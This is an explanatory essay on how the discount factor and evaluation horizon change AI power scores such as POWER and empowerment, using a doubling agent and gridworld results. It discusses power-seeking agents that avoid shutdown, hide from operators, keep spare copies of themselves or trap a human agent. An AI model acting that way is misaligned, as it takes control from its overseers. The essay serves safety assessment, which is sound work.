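# Discounting, time horizons and compounding growth in measures of AI power

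## What a power score is and where time enters it

A power score is a numerical measure of how much an agent could bring about from its present position. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several such scores, reasoning that an AI system with little power can do little damage, whatever its goals. The scores come mostly from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Anyone computing a score must first choose how far into the future to look, and that choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

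Suppose agent A holds a constant 100 units of some resource, such as money or rented computers, while agent B holds one unit and doubles its holding every month. Today A is more dangerous, because it holds a hundred times as much. B will have 64 units after six months, still fewer than A, but 128 after seven, and its lead will keep growing from then on. Which agent is more dangerous therefore depends on the date. A's position can be described by its stock alone, but B's requires both a stock and a growth rate. Anyone who compares only the stocks has chosen today as the date, perhaps without noticing. For a later date, the comparison also depends on whether B is still running by then. If someone switches B off after three months, it will never have held more than eight units, and A will have been the bigger problem throughout.

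A safety assessor has to decide how closely to watch an agent, or whether to release it at all, and she wants a score that gives her grounds for calling the agent harmless. Scoring a strong agent too low is worse for her than scoring a weak agent too high, because she would drop precautions she needed rather than take some she didn't. A low score is therefore useful to her only if every agent that could become dangerous within the period she is responsible for would have scored higher.

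### States, rewards and discounting

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that better satisfy the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

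Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a short run. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. Its next action brings a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65, where it takes action 2 again. This time it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state can have different results, as long as the probabilities of those results stay the same. The time steps can have any length. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, mention decisions made every millisecond and others made twice a day.

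An agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total reward, and infinite totals are not useful for comparing policies. The standard remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The optimal value of a state s, written V*(s, γ), is the largest discounted total that any policy can achieve on average starting from s.

With γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 10. With γ = 0.99 they add up to 100. This sum, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. It is only a rough number because rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, rewards ten or more steps away carry about 35% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead defines the effective horizon as the point where half the weight remains, which is between six and seven steps for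 γ = 0.9 and about 69 for γ = 0.99.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent's best route depends on how it counts future rewards, even though the routes and their rewards stay the same. The agent has three routes, and those with larger rewards take longer to reach them. If it counts only the next five steps, the routes are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. If only the long-run average reward per step matters, the third is best, at 11. If γ is lowered to 0.2, the first is best again.

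The horizon set by γ is also measured in steps, not days. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives the real-time horizon as the length of a step divided by 1−γ, so for a fixed γ the horizon shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. With monthly steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of a little over eight years, far past the month in which agent B overtakes agent A. With daily steps, the same γ gives a horizon of only 100 days, by which time B has about ten units and still looks weak. The solution is to choose the real-time horizon first and calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), a paper on engine control, does this in one set-up, where steps of 10 time units and a desired horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9.

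### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built their measure, POWER, out of these parts:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The bracketed term is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s under one particular reward function, minus the reward for being in s already. Turner and colleagues subtract the present reward because they want to measure the agent's control over the future, and the agent has no control over where it starts.

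The factor in front, (1−γ)/γ, corrects for scale. As γ approaches 1, the sum of the discount weights grows without limit, and optimal value tends to do the same. Without the present reward, the remaining weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … sum to γ/(1−γ). The factor is the reciprocal of this sum, so multiplying by it makes the weights sum to one for any γ. At γ = 0.9, for example, the remaining weights sum to 9 and the factor is 1/9. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, and if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

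POWER averages over goals because Turner and colleagues borrow from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with nearly anything they might want, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals are out of reach. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who ran experiments with POWER in small mazes, suggests imagining an agent that knows it will have a goal later but doesn't yet know which one. A person in that position would save money, make contacts and learn things likely to be useful.

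The simplest worked case in Turner and colleagues compares two states, with the reward of each state drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the first, a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. In the second, the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighboring state and stay there forever. It takes the better option, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. The formula gives the same results. At γ = 0.9, the optimal value averages 5 in the dead end and 6.5 in the state with two options. Subtracting the average present reward of 0.5 from each and dividing by 9 gives 1/2 and 2/3.

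But someone has to choose the pool of goals, and that choice affects the score. If the pool contains only the goal of staying in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER, as Turner and colleagues point out. A commenter on Harris's post raised a case that should concern an assessor more. A machine that is excellent at making paperclips and hopeless at everything else would average badly across goals, yet most people would call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would first gather general-purpose means, which raise POWER, and only then use them to make paperclips. This seems right for agents that need a gathering phase, but it doesn't address an agent that can do its damage directly.

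Optimal value also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy, even if it doesn't know which policy that is. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. An assessor may still prefer the original measure because it errs on the side of overrating the agent's power.

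Time enters POWER in two places. One is the transition rule, where a modeller can specify that B's single unit becomes two units next month. The other is γ, which sets how much next year's holding counts today. No choice of γ can make up for leaving the doubling out of the transition rule, and even if the doubling is included, a small γ can make it barely affect the score. Empowerment, a rival measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations, uses a fixed number of steps instead of γ. Turner and colleagues rightly object that this number is arbitrary, but the modeller also has to choose a value for γ.

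### Discounting as the chance of being stopped

Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. The last reading gives an assessor no reason to prefer one γ to another. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give the interest rate as (1−γ)/γ, which is about 11% a step when γ = 0.9. Discounting at an interest rate suits an investor, but it is hard to see why a catastrophe next year should weigh less than the same catastrophe today only because it comes later.

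It is more useful to read the discount factor γ as a survival probability. Suppose every reward counts in full, but after each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. The agent collects a reward t steps ahead only if the process is still running, which has probability γ^t, the same as the discount weight. The expected total before the random stop therefore equals the discounted value, and the average run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps. The hazard rate, the chance per step that something ends the run, is 1−γ. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of someone shutting down a robot.

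If γ is read as the probability that the agent survives each step, it can be checked against facts. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. An assessor who also uses hourly steps but sets γ = 0.99 has assumed, in effect, that the agent has less than one chance in five of running for a week. She may have good reasons for that assumption, but she probably hasn't considered it.

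The equivalence holds only if the stopping has nothing to do with what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where the end depends on states or actions. This is a problem for safety work, because an agent that can hide from its operators, or keep a spare copy of itself on another machine, has a hazard rate that falls as its position improves. Turner and colleagues give some reason to expect agents to seek such positions. They prove that, when only long-run average reward counts, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in the environments they consider, though their theorems cover optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. An assessor who uses a constant γ therefore gives too little weight to the distant future of the agents most likely to reach it.

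### Planning, evaluation and the length of a test

Harris uses γ for the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses actions. This is natural if the question is which positions an agent will find worth seeking. An assessor measuring what the agent could do needs an evaluation horizon, which is how far ahead she looks, and there is no reason for it to match the agent's planning horizon.

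Reinforcement-learning researchers already separate the discount factor used to evaluate an agent from the one the agent uses to plan. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) allows the second to be smaller than the first. It notes that on Atari video games, a common test bed, researchers score the program with γ = 1, so that late points count in full, but typically train it with a lower γ. Planning over a shorter horizon can even produce better results when they are judged over the longer one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues) showed this for agents that estimate their model of the world from data. When data are scarce, the model's errors accumulate over a long plan.

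So a short planning horizon is weak evidence of short reach. Agent B might look only a day ahead and reinvest its takings each evening out of habit, and its stock would still double every month. If an assessor responsible for the coming year puts B's one-day horizon into the POWER formula, the score will cover only B's position over a day.

The duration of a test is also a separate matter. B's stock grows by about 17% in a week of observation, which could easily be mistaken for noise. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, adds to the confusion by publishing a figure called a "time horizon". This figure is a task horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty,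 and explained that the figure represents the human labour a model can replace. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. It also does not limit how long the consequences last, since a reinvestment scheme may consist entirely of one-hour tasks repeated for a year.

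## How a POWER score changes with the discount factor

The discount factor γ determines how a POWER score weights near and distant steps. After normalisation, a reward t steps ahead has weight (1−γ)γ^(t−1), so the next step has weight 1−γ. At γ = 0.01, the next step has 99% of the weight. At γ = 0.99, it has 1%, and the first hundred steps together have 63%.

### When only the next step counts

As γ approaches 0, the score approaches the average reward of the best state the agent can reach in one step, though it is undefined at γ = 0 itself because the formula divides by γ. The examples here and below again assume that rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of n such draws averages n/(n+1), so an agent that can move to any of n states scores close to n/(n+1) when γ is near 0, no matter what those states lead to.

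In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when γ = 0, an agent choosing where to go next gains the most POWER by entering the state with the most possible next states. This holds whatever the reward distribution, provided that all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution and actions have deterministic results.

A machine that can choose among five display settings therefore scores 5/6, while a machine deciding whether to copy the keys to a data centre scores 2/3. Copying the keys may give the second machine many more options, but only after the next step.

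### Junctions and central cells

Harris measured how POWER scores change as the discount factor γ rises, using gridworlds, small mazes where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays where it is. He drew sets of random rewards, with one reward for each cell, worked out the best policy for each set, and averaged the results into a POWER score for each cell. He repeated this for values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99.

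On a three-by-three grid, the centre scored higher than the corners. Counting the available moves gives the same ranking when γ is low. The agent has five possible next cells from the centre, four from an edge and three from a corner, so the scores near γ = 0 should be about 0.83, 0.80 and 0.75.

A maze of 31 cells is more informative, because a cell can have many neighbours and still be far from most of the maze. At γ = 0.01 the scores depended almost entirely on the type of cell. Junctions scored highest, then corridors, then dead ends, and all junctions scored roughly the same wherever they were. Harris compared two junctions, each with three exits. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the other it can reach any cell in seven steps or fewer. This difference hardly mattered at γ = 0.01, because rewards after the first step are discounted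 to almost nothing. At γ = 0.99 the better-connected junction scored clearly higher, and the high scores were concentrated around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells when comparing γ = 0.99 with a value of 0.1 or lower.

Two assessors who agree about the maze and the pool of goals can still disagree about which cells are powerful if they use different discount factors. The map of POWER scores has many roughly equal high points at a low discount factor and a few at a high one.

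A later experiment put two agents in the 31-cell maze, one representing a human and the other an AI. Harris trained the human agent first, fixed its policies, and then let the AI agent learn the best response to each. The agents had unrelated goals and could not occupy the same cell. With a high γ, the AI agent had its highest POWER exactly where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. With a low γ, these positions gave it no visible advantage.

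Harris noticed that the advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose, though he calls this anecdotal and shows no data. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a single agent's POWER can change with γ in a fixed environment, so it cannot jump. The abruptness may come from the human agent, whose discount factor rose at the same time and whose policies may have switched, or just from the colouring of the maps. In any case, an assessor who scored this AI agent only at a low γ would have missed the trap.

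### Does a longer horizon always raise the score?

In a footnote, Harris claims that absolute POWER always rises as the agent looks further ahead, because a far-sighted agent can consider more possibilities and so never does worse than a short-sighted one. If this were true in general, an assessor who was unsure which γ to use could pick a large one and know that any error would overstate the agent's POWER.

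A POWER score can rise or fall as the discount factor γ increases. Optimal value rises with γ as long as rewards are never negative, but the factor (1−γ)/γ in the POWER formula falls.

Turner and colleagues give the formula for a case where POWER falls as γ rises, though they use the case for another purpose. The agent starts in a home state, where it can stay indefinitely. It can also visit one neighbouring state, but must return home on the next step. For any γ, the agent stays if home has the higher reward and goes back and forth if the neighbour does.

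On the odd-numbered steps the agent is always in the better of the two states, which averages 2/3. On the even-numbered steps it is always at home, and since home is the better state half the time and the worse state the other half, these steps average 1/2. The odd steps have total weight 1/(1+γ) and the even steps γ/(1+γ), which gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

The POWER score is 0.667 near γ = 0, 0.611 at γ = 0.5 and 0.583 at γ = 1. It falls because a higher γ gives more weight to the forced returns.

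The score can also rise and then fall as γ increases. In one of Turner's examples, the agent chooses between two states, then among three, and then ends up in a single final state. With uniform rewards, its score rises slightly, from 0.667 to 0.674 at γ = 1/6, as the choice among three begins to count. It then falls to 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

Yet the footnote is correct for Harris's own grids, where the agent can stay in any cell. The reason is easier to see if we again treat γ as a survival probability and read POWER as the reward of the state where the agent ends up. A run that lasts at least one step stops after exactly t steps with probability (1−γ)γ^(t−1), which is also the weight of a reward t steps ahead. So for any single goal, the agent's normalised value is the average reward of the state it is in when the run stops.

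A long-lived agent with γ = 0.99 can imitate a short-lived agent with γ = 0.9 by following the same policy and, after each step, stopping for good with probability 1/11. Its chance of making a further move is then 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, the same as the short-lived agent's. So the two agents end up in each state with the same probability and earn the same reward on average. In a Markov decision process, acting at random or remembering the past never beats the best fixed policy, so the long-lived agent's best fixed policy must do at least as well as this imitation. The same argument works for any two discount factors γ₁ < γ₂ if the long-lived agent stops with probability 1 − γ₁/γ₂ after each step.

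The argument works for each goal separately, so it also works for the average over goals, and it allows negative rewards. But it requires that the agent can stay, with certainty, in every state it might reach. In the example with the forced return, the agent can stay at home but not next door, and this restriction is enough to make the score fall.

Many real positions are more like the place next door, because the access they give can end. A lease on computers runs out, an administrator changes a stolen password, or a seller fixes the software flaw that an intruder was using. An assessor who models such positions can't assume that a larger γ is the cautious choice.

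### The undiscounted limit

As γ approaches 1, the total weight on any fixed number of early steps shrinks toward zero, and only the long-run average reward per step matters. The value POWER approaches is called its undiscounted limit. This limit always exists when the number of states is finite and rewards are bounded, because the score cannot change too fast with γ.

In the limit, at γ = 1, the score depends on how the agent could divide its time among the states over an endless run. What happens before the agent settles into one of these long-run patterns makes no difference. An agent in a dead end must spend all its time there. The agent with the forced return can spend all its time at home or split it evenly between the two states. Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition 6.12) that if the patterns available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state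 has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most pools of goals.

"Most" here means that, for any pool of goals, reshuffling which states get which rewards in every possible way produces at least as many pools that favour the first state as pools that favour the second. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, as in Harris's grids, reshuffling changes nothing, so the first state has at least as much POWER as the second. For other pools, every reshuffling counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real designer would be more likely to choose some than others.

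As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the POWER scores of two neighbouring states also converge if an agent can move between them with certainty, in either direction, in one step. If all rewards lie between b and c, the scores differ by at most (c−b)(1−γ), because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one. The move takes one step, which has weight 1−γ, and the agent can lose at most c−b on that step.

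Each additional step between two states can add the same amount again to the difference in their POWER. In Harris's maze, the well-connected junction is within seven steps of every cell, so at γ = 0.99 no cell can score more than 0.07 below it. As γ approaches 1, all the scores approach 31/32, or about 0.97, because the agent can walk from any cell to the best of the 31 cells and stay there. The colours in Harris's animation run from the lowest to the highest score in each frame, so the middle of the maze stands out even when it scores only slightly higher. A far-sighted agent that starts in a corner still loses some reward on its way to a distant goal, but POWER spreads this loss over a longer future as γ rises.

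Turner also points out that at γ = 1, an agent cannot expect any action to raise its POWER score. Whatever it could do after moving to another state already counts in full towards its present score, because the time it takes to get there has no weight. Formally, an action is POWER-seeking if it leads to states with higher POWER than the alternatives do, so if the agent can stay where it is, staying is as POWER-seeking as any other action.

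In one of his examples, the ranking of actions by POWER changes with γ. An agent can stay where it is, go up or go down. Near γ = 0, going down brings the most POWER because it leads to the state with the most next states. Near γ = 1, going up brings more POWER than going down, and staying brings at least as much as going up.

### What happens to growth at γ = 1

Suppose the transition rule includes agent B's monthly doubling as a certainty, up to a ceiling that is needed because the theorems require a finite number of states. At γ = 1, B's score with one unit is at least as high as its score at the ceiling, and at least as high as the score of another agent that already holds that much and can do the same things with it. This property should appeal to an assessor who worries about overlooking small but growing agents, because B's latent power counts in full even though B can do very little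 today.

But the same property makes the score useless for tracking B over time. B's score never rises as B grows from one unit to 128, so an alarm triggered by increases in POWER would never go off. The score may even fall, if growing removes the option of staying small and some goals would have favoured that option.

At γ = 1, the score also doesn't depend on how fast B grows, because all finite delays count equally. B gets the same score whether it can reach the ceiling in a week or needs a thousand years. An assessor responsible for the coming year needs to tell these two cases apart, perhaps more than she needs to know anything else about B. At any γ below 1, a longer wait for better options changes the score.

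Suppose a program guesses a key once per second, and each guess has a one in a million chance of being right. With no penalty for guessing and nobody stopping it, the program needs about twelve days on average. If the chance were one in a trillion, it would need more than 30,000 years. Both programs eventually find the key with probability 1, so at γ = 1 they get the same score as if they already had it. The result then depends entirely on whether the assessor entered the chance of success as tiny or as zero, and she may have had no good reason for either.

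The risk of permanent failure does affect the score. Suppose B has one attempt at growing. It succeeds with probability 0.8, which leads to a state with a POWER of 0.9, and otherwise leaves B in a dead end with a POWER of 0.5. B's score at γ = 1 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The undiscounted limit therefore depends on how likely growth is to succeed, but not on when it happens.

### Powerful for ten steps

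The undiscounted limit can also be wrong in the opposite direction, with a dangerous agent scored as powerless. Suppose an agent has ten steps before someone shuts it down for good. At each step it can choose among a thousand actions, each leading to a different state, and its choice doesn't restrict what it can do next. It has 10^30 possible courses of action over the ten steps, but it ends up in the same shutdown state whichever one it takes.

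The agent can pick the best of a thousand states at every step, which averages 1000/1001, and the first ten steps have a total weight of 1−γ^10. The shutdown state averages 1/2 and has the remaining weight, γ^10. The score is therefore

POWER = (1−γ^10) × 1000/1001 + γ^10 × 1/2

| Starting position | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, or any other dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
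| A choice between two options | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Home, with a neighbour and a forced return | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Ten steps with a thousand actions, then shutdown | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.548 | 0.500 |

At γ = 1 the agent scores 0.5, the same as if someone had already shut it down. This is the lowest score any state can have when rewards are uniform and independent. The agent scores higher than one with a modest choice between two options as long as γ is below about 0.96 (an effective horizon of 25 steps), and lower when γ is above that. If the ten steps are ten minutes inside a bank's payment system, ranking the agent below the one with two options is wrong for safety purposes.

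The period before shutdown can be much longer than ten steps. Suppose one assessor uses a transition rule that gives B a 1% chance of permanent shutdown every month, which B can do nothing to reduce. B will run for 100 months on average, but it is certain to stop eventually, so its score at γ = 1 is 0.5. A second assessor could leave shutdown out of the transition rule and express the same hazard rate by setting γ = 0.99. Her score would reflect what B can do in those 100 months. Both assessors believe the same things about B, but the first assessor's score leaves out the entire period in which B could do harm.

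Part of the problem is treating shutdown as a single state, which assumes that nothing the agent did makes a lasting difference. Safety assessors rarely believe this. In Turner and colleagues' *Pac-Man* example, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game. An assessor can similarly give each lasting result of the agent's actions its own final state. If the last of the ten steps alone can leave the world in a thousand different permanent conditions, the score at γ = 1 returns to 0.999.

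This repair may undermine Turner and colleagues' argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The argument relies on the agent having more ways to carry on than ways to be off. If the model has a separate shutdown state for every condition of the world, that may no longer be true, and both sets of options have to be counted again.

### Which theorems hold at which γ

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every γ from 0 to 1. Their Proposition 6.6 says that if every course of action available from one state has a counterpart with the same timing from another state, the second state has at least as much POWER for most pools of goals. The counterparts match step by step, so the result holds however the steps are weighted. Proposition 6.9 extends this to actions. Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more possibilities open tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal.

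The authors admit that few environments have the symmetry these two results need. For example, an agent that must grow for six months before it can do what a larger agent can do now has no course of action during those months that matches the larger agent's. So the results that hold for every γ usually can't show whether a small, growing stock or a large, constant one gives an agent more POWER.

All of these comparisons hold the pool of goals fixed while γ varies. This matters because Turner and colleagues also prove that, for any goal and any γ strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct another goal that has exactly the same optimal policies at a different γ. When the new γ is close to 0, for example, each state's new reward is nearly equal to its old long-term value, so an agent pursuing immediate reward takes the same route as a far-sighted agent with the original goal. Changing γ therefore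 changes which goals lead to which optimal behaviour, without creating new kinds of optimal behaviour. With a fixed pool of goals, this changes the average.

Proposition 6.12, on long-run patterns and POWER, and Theorem 6.13 both apply only at γ = 1. Theorem 6.13 concerns what agents do rather than what they could do. It shows that when only long-run average reward counts, optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run patterns. Both results apply to many more environments than the propositions that hold for every γ, because they don't depend on what happens before the agent settles into a long-run pattern.

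POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so for every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment, and the threshold could be 0.9 or 0.999999. The continuity result doesn't cover Theorem 6.13, and Turner and colleagues leave what tends to be optimal at a γ just below 1 to future work.

Turner states in his thesis that the ranking of all states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. This threshold is separate from the one at which optimal policies stop changing. His short proof has a gap, because it relies on POWER changing at a limited rate, and two curves that do so can still cross infinitely often as they approach the limit. The result holds if the pool contains finitely many goals, because each score is then a ratio of polynomials in γ on each of a finite number of intervals,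 so two scores can swap places only finitely many times. Even so, the theorem doesn't give the value of γ at which the last swap happens.

A state's POWER also does not always predict whether an agent will go there. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a state with a POWER of 2/3, both measured at γ = 1 with uniform rewards. The higher-scoring state gives access to everything the other one does and more. But for two thirds of the possible goals, moving to the lower-scoring state is optimal, because going through the higher-scoring one would be a detour.

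The most important claim for growth is Turner and colleagues' conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They extrapolate this from their results on shutdown and long-run patterns. It seems plausible, since resources help with many goals and a patient agent loses little by waiting for them. But measuring POWER at exactly γ = 1 can't confirm the conjecture, because accumulating resources doesn't increase an agent's POWER at that value. Anyone who wants the score to reflect accumulation has to use a γ below 1 and decide how far below.

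## Power measures that look a fixed number of steps ahead

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents that have no particular task. It is a rival to POWER that uses a fixed number of steps instead of γ. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness without referring to goals, whereas POWER averages over goals.

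### Counting what an agent can bring about

An agent in state s picks a sequence of n actions, A, carries it out without reacting to anything on the way, and then makes an observation, S. The mutual information between the two, I(A; S), is the uncertainty about S beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A. The n-step empowerment of s is the largest mutual information that any way of picking the sequence at random can produce:

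E_n(s) = the maximum of I(A; S), over all probability distributions on A

Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity and measure it in bits. The random choice is only a way to measure how much difference the agent's actions could make, not a prediction of how it will act.

If each sequence has only one possible result, knowing A removes all uncertainty about S. The mutual information then equals the uncertainty about S, which is largest when all reachable observations are equally likely. So in a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach in n steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. It can reach four results in one step, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. Chance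 lowers empowerment. If two actions lead to the same results with the same probabilities, an observer can't tell which one the agent chose, so they count as one action.

Empowerment also counts only results that the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can push the box but can't detect it scores as if there were no box. If it gains a sensor for the box, its empowerment near the box rises, although it can't do anything new. An agent that copies itself to a machine it can't check on gains nothing by this measure, so an assessor would do better to replace the agent's sensors with her own list of differences that matter.

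### Too few steps and too many

With n = 1, only the adjacent cells count. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Suppose the room is three cells by three and each agent can move in four directions or stay put. An agent at the centre of the room or anywhere in the field can reach five cells in one step, which gives 2.32 bits. At n = 2, the agent in the room can reach nine cells and the agent in the field can reach 13. At n = 10, the numbers are nine and 221.

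The opposite problem appears when n is very large. In a maze of 100 cells, 5-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to about 46 reachable cells. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one position to another. POWER scores in Harris's maze converged similarly as γ approached 1.

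A flat map is a serious problem for an agent that needs to decide where to go, which is the use Klyubin and colleagues had in mind. It matters less to an assessor comparing two agents in different surroundings, since a maze of 1,000 cells still scores higher than one of 100. The assessor has more reason to worry about things just beyond the horizon. In the grid with the box, an agent too far away to reach the box within n steps gets the same score as if there were no box. Similarly, if a program needs eight steps to get a password, its 7-step empowerment does not count anything the password would open.

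Turner and colleagues raise a different objection, describing an environment in which a state's empowerment has no limit as n grows because it depends on whether n is odd or even. This happens in a hallway with two rooms if the agent has to move at every step and each room leads only back to the hallway. An agent that starts in the hallway is in one of the two rooms after an odd number of steps, so the hallway's empowerment is 1 bit, and is back in the hallway after an even number, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The hallway's POWER score does have a limit as γ approaches 1, because it averages over the odd and even steps.

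This happens because n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent is after n steps. The agent from the previous section, which has a thousand actions at each of ten steps before shutdown, has an empowerment of 9.97 bits at n = 10 and zero at n = 11.

| Starting position (scores in bits) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a three-by-three room | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
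| Open field | 2.32 | 3.70 | 7.79 | 8.05 |
| Hallway with two rooms and a forced return | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten steps with a thousand actions, then shutdown | 9.97 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0 |

An assessor could calculate the score for every n up to some large number and look at the whole curve, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n. With five actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues propose trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different results. The estimate rises toward the true value as the sample grows, but slowly if some results are rare. In one of their test cases, there are ten possible results, one of which comes from 91% of the sequences and the other nine from 1% each. By their formula, a sample of 100 sequences produces about 6.7 of the ten results on average, which gives an estimate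 of 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3.

This error is dangerous for an assessor because it understates the agent's power, and growth makes it worse. Suppose an agent can spend or reinvest its earnings at each of 20 steps. Only about one in a million random sequences reinvests every time, so a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss the largest stock the agent could reach.

### What the logarithm does to growth

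Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit. Suppose the number of states an agent can reach equals its stock. Agent A's 100 units then give 6.64 bits at every horizon, while agent B, doubling monthly from one unit, scores n bits when the assessor looks n months ahead. B's score grows linearly even though its stock grows exponentially, and it passes A's score in the seventh month, just as B's stock passes A's. Taking the logarithm never changes which of two agents scores higher at a given horizon.

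Scoring in bits makes the difference look smaller. After 14 months B holds 164 times as much as A, but its score is only about twice as high. If the danger threshold is a million units, or about 20 bits, B reaches half the threshold score when it holds a thousand units, which is a thousandth of the threshold amount. An error of one bit looks small on a scale of 20, but it means the estimate of the stock is off by a factor of two.

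A straight line is still useful, because an assessor who knows its slope can work out when it will cross the threshold. When B's score is halfway to the threshold, half the time has passed, since ten more doublings will take B from a thousand units to a million. The assessor needs scores for at least two horizons to find the slope.

How much the logarithm compresses growth also depends on what counts as a state. If B's units are money and only the amount it spends matters, then 128 units allow 129 different results, and B scores about 7 bits. If the units are computers that B can switch on or off independently, 128 of them allow 2^128 combinations, and B scores 128 bits. In the second case the score doubles whenever the stock does, so its growth stays exponential. But this is true only if the observation records each computer separately. If it records only how many are switched on, B again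 scores about 7 bits.

### Two attempts to avoid choosing n

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) replace the single horizon with a weighted sum over many. Their discounted empowerment adds up the 1-step score, λ times the 2-step score, λ² times the 3-step score and so on, up to the length of an episode. λ works like a discount factor, but they stress that it isn't the γ of reinforcement learning, because it applies to whole empowerment scores and not to rewards.

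Schneider and colleagues used the discounted sum to train agents in a gridworld. Each agent first learned to seek positions with high empowerment, then had to learn to reach a particular goal. In one comparison, they trained agents with several fixed horizons and with the discounted sum, and tested them on every possible goal in the grid. Agents learned the goals more slowly when the fixed horizon was too short or too long, and the empowerment map for the 32-step horizon was mostly flat. The discounted sum did best. Its results hardly depended on λ, so the researchers set λ to 0.95 throughout.

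This result probably depends on the gridworld, so it may not remove the need to choose a horizon in other environments. When nearly every cell can reach nearly every other, the long-horizon terms add almost the same amount to every cell's score, so the short-horizon terms determine the ranking, whatever λ is.

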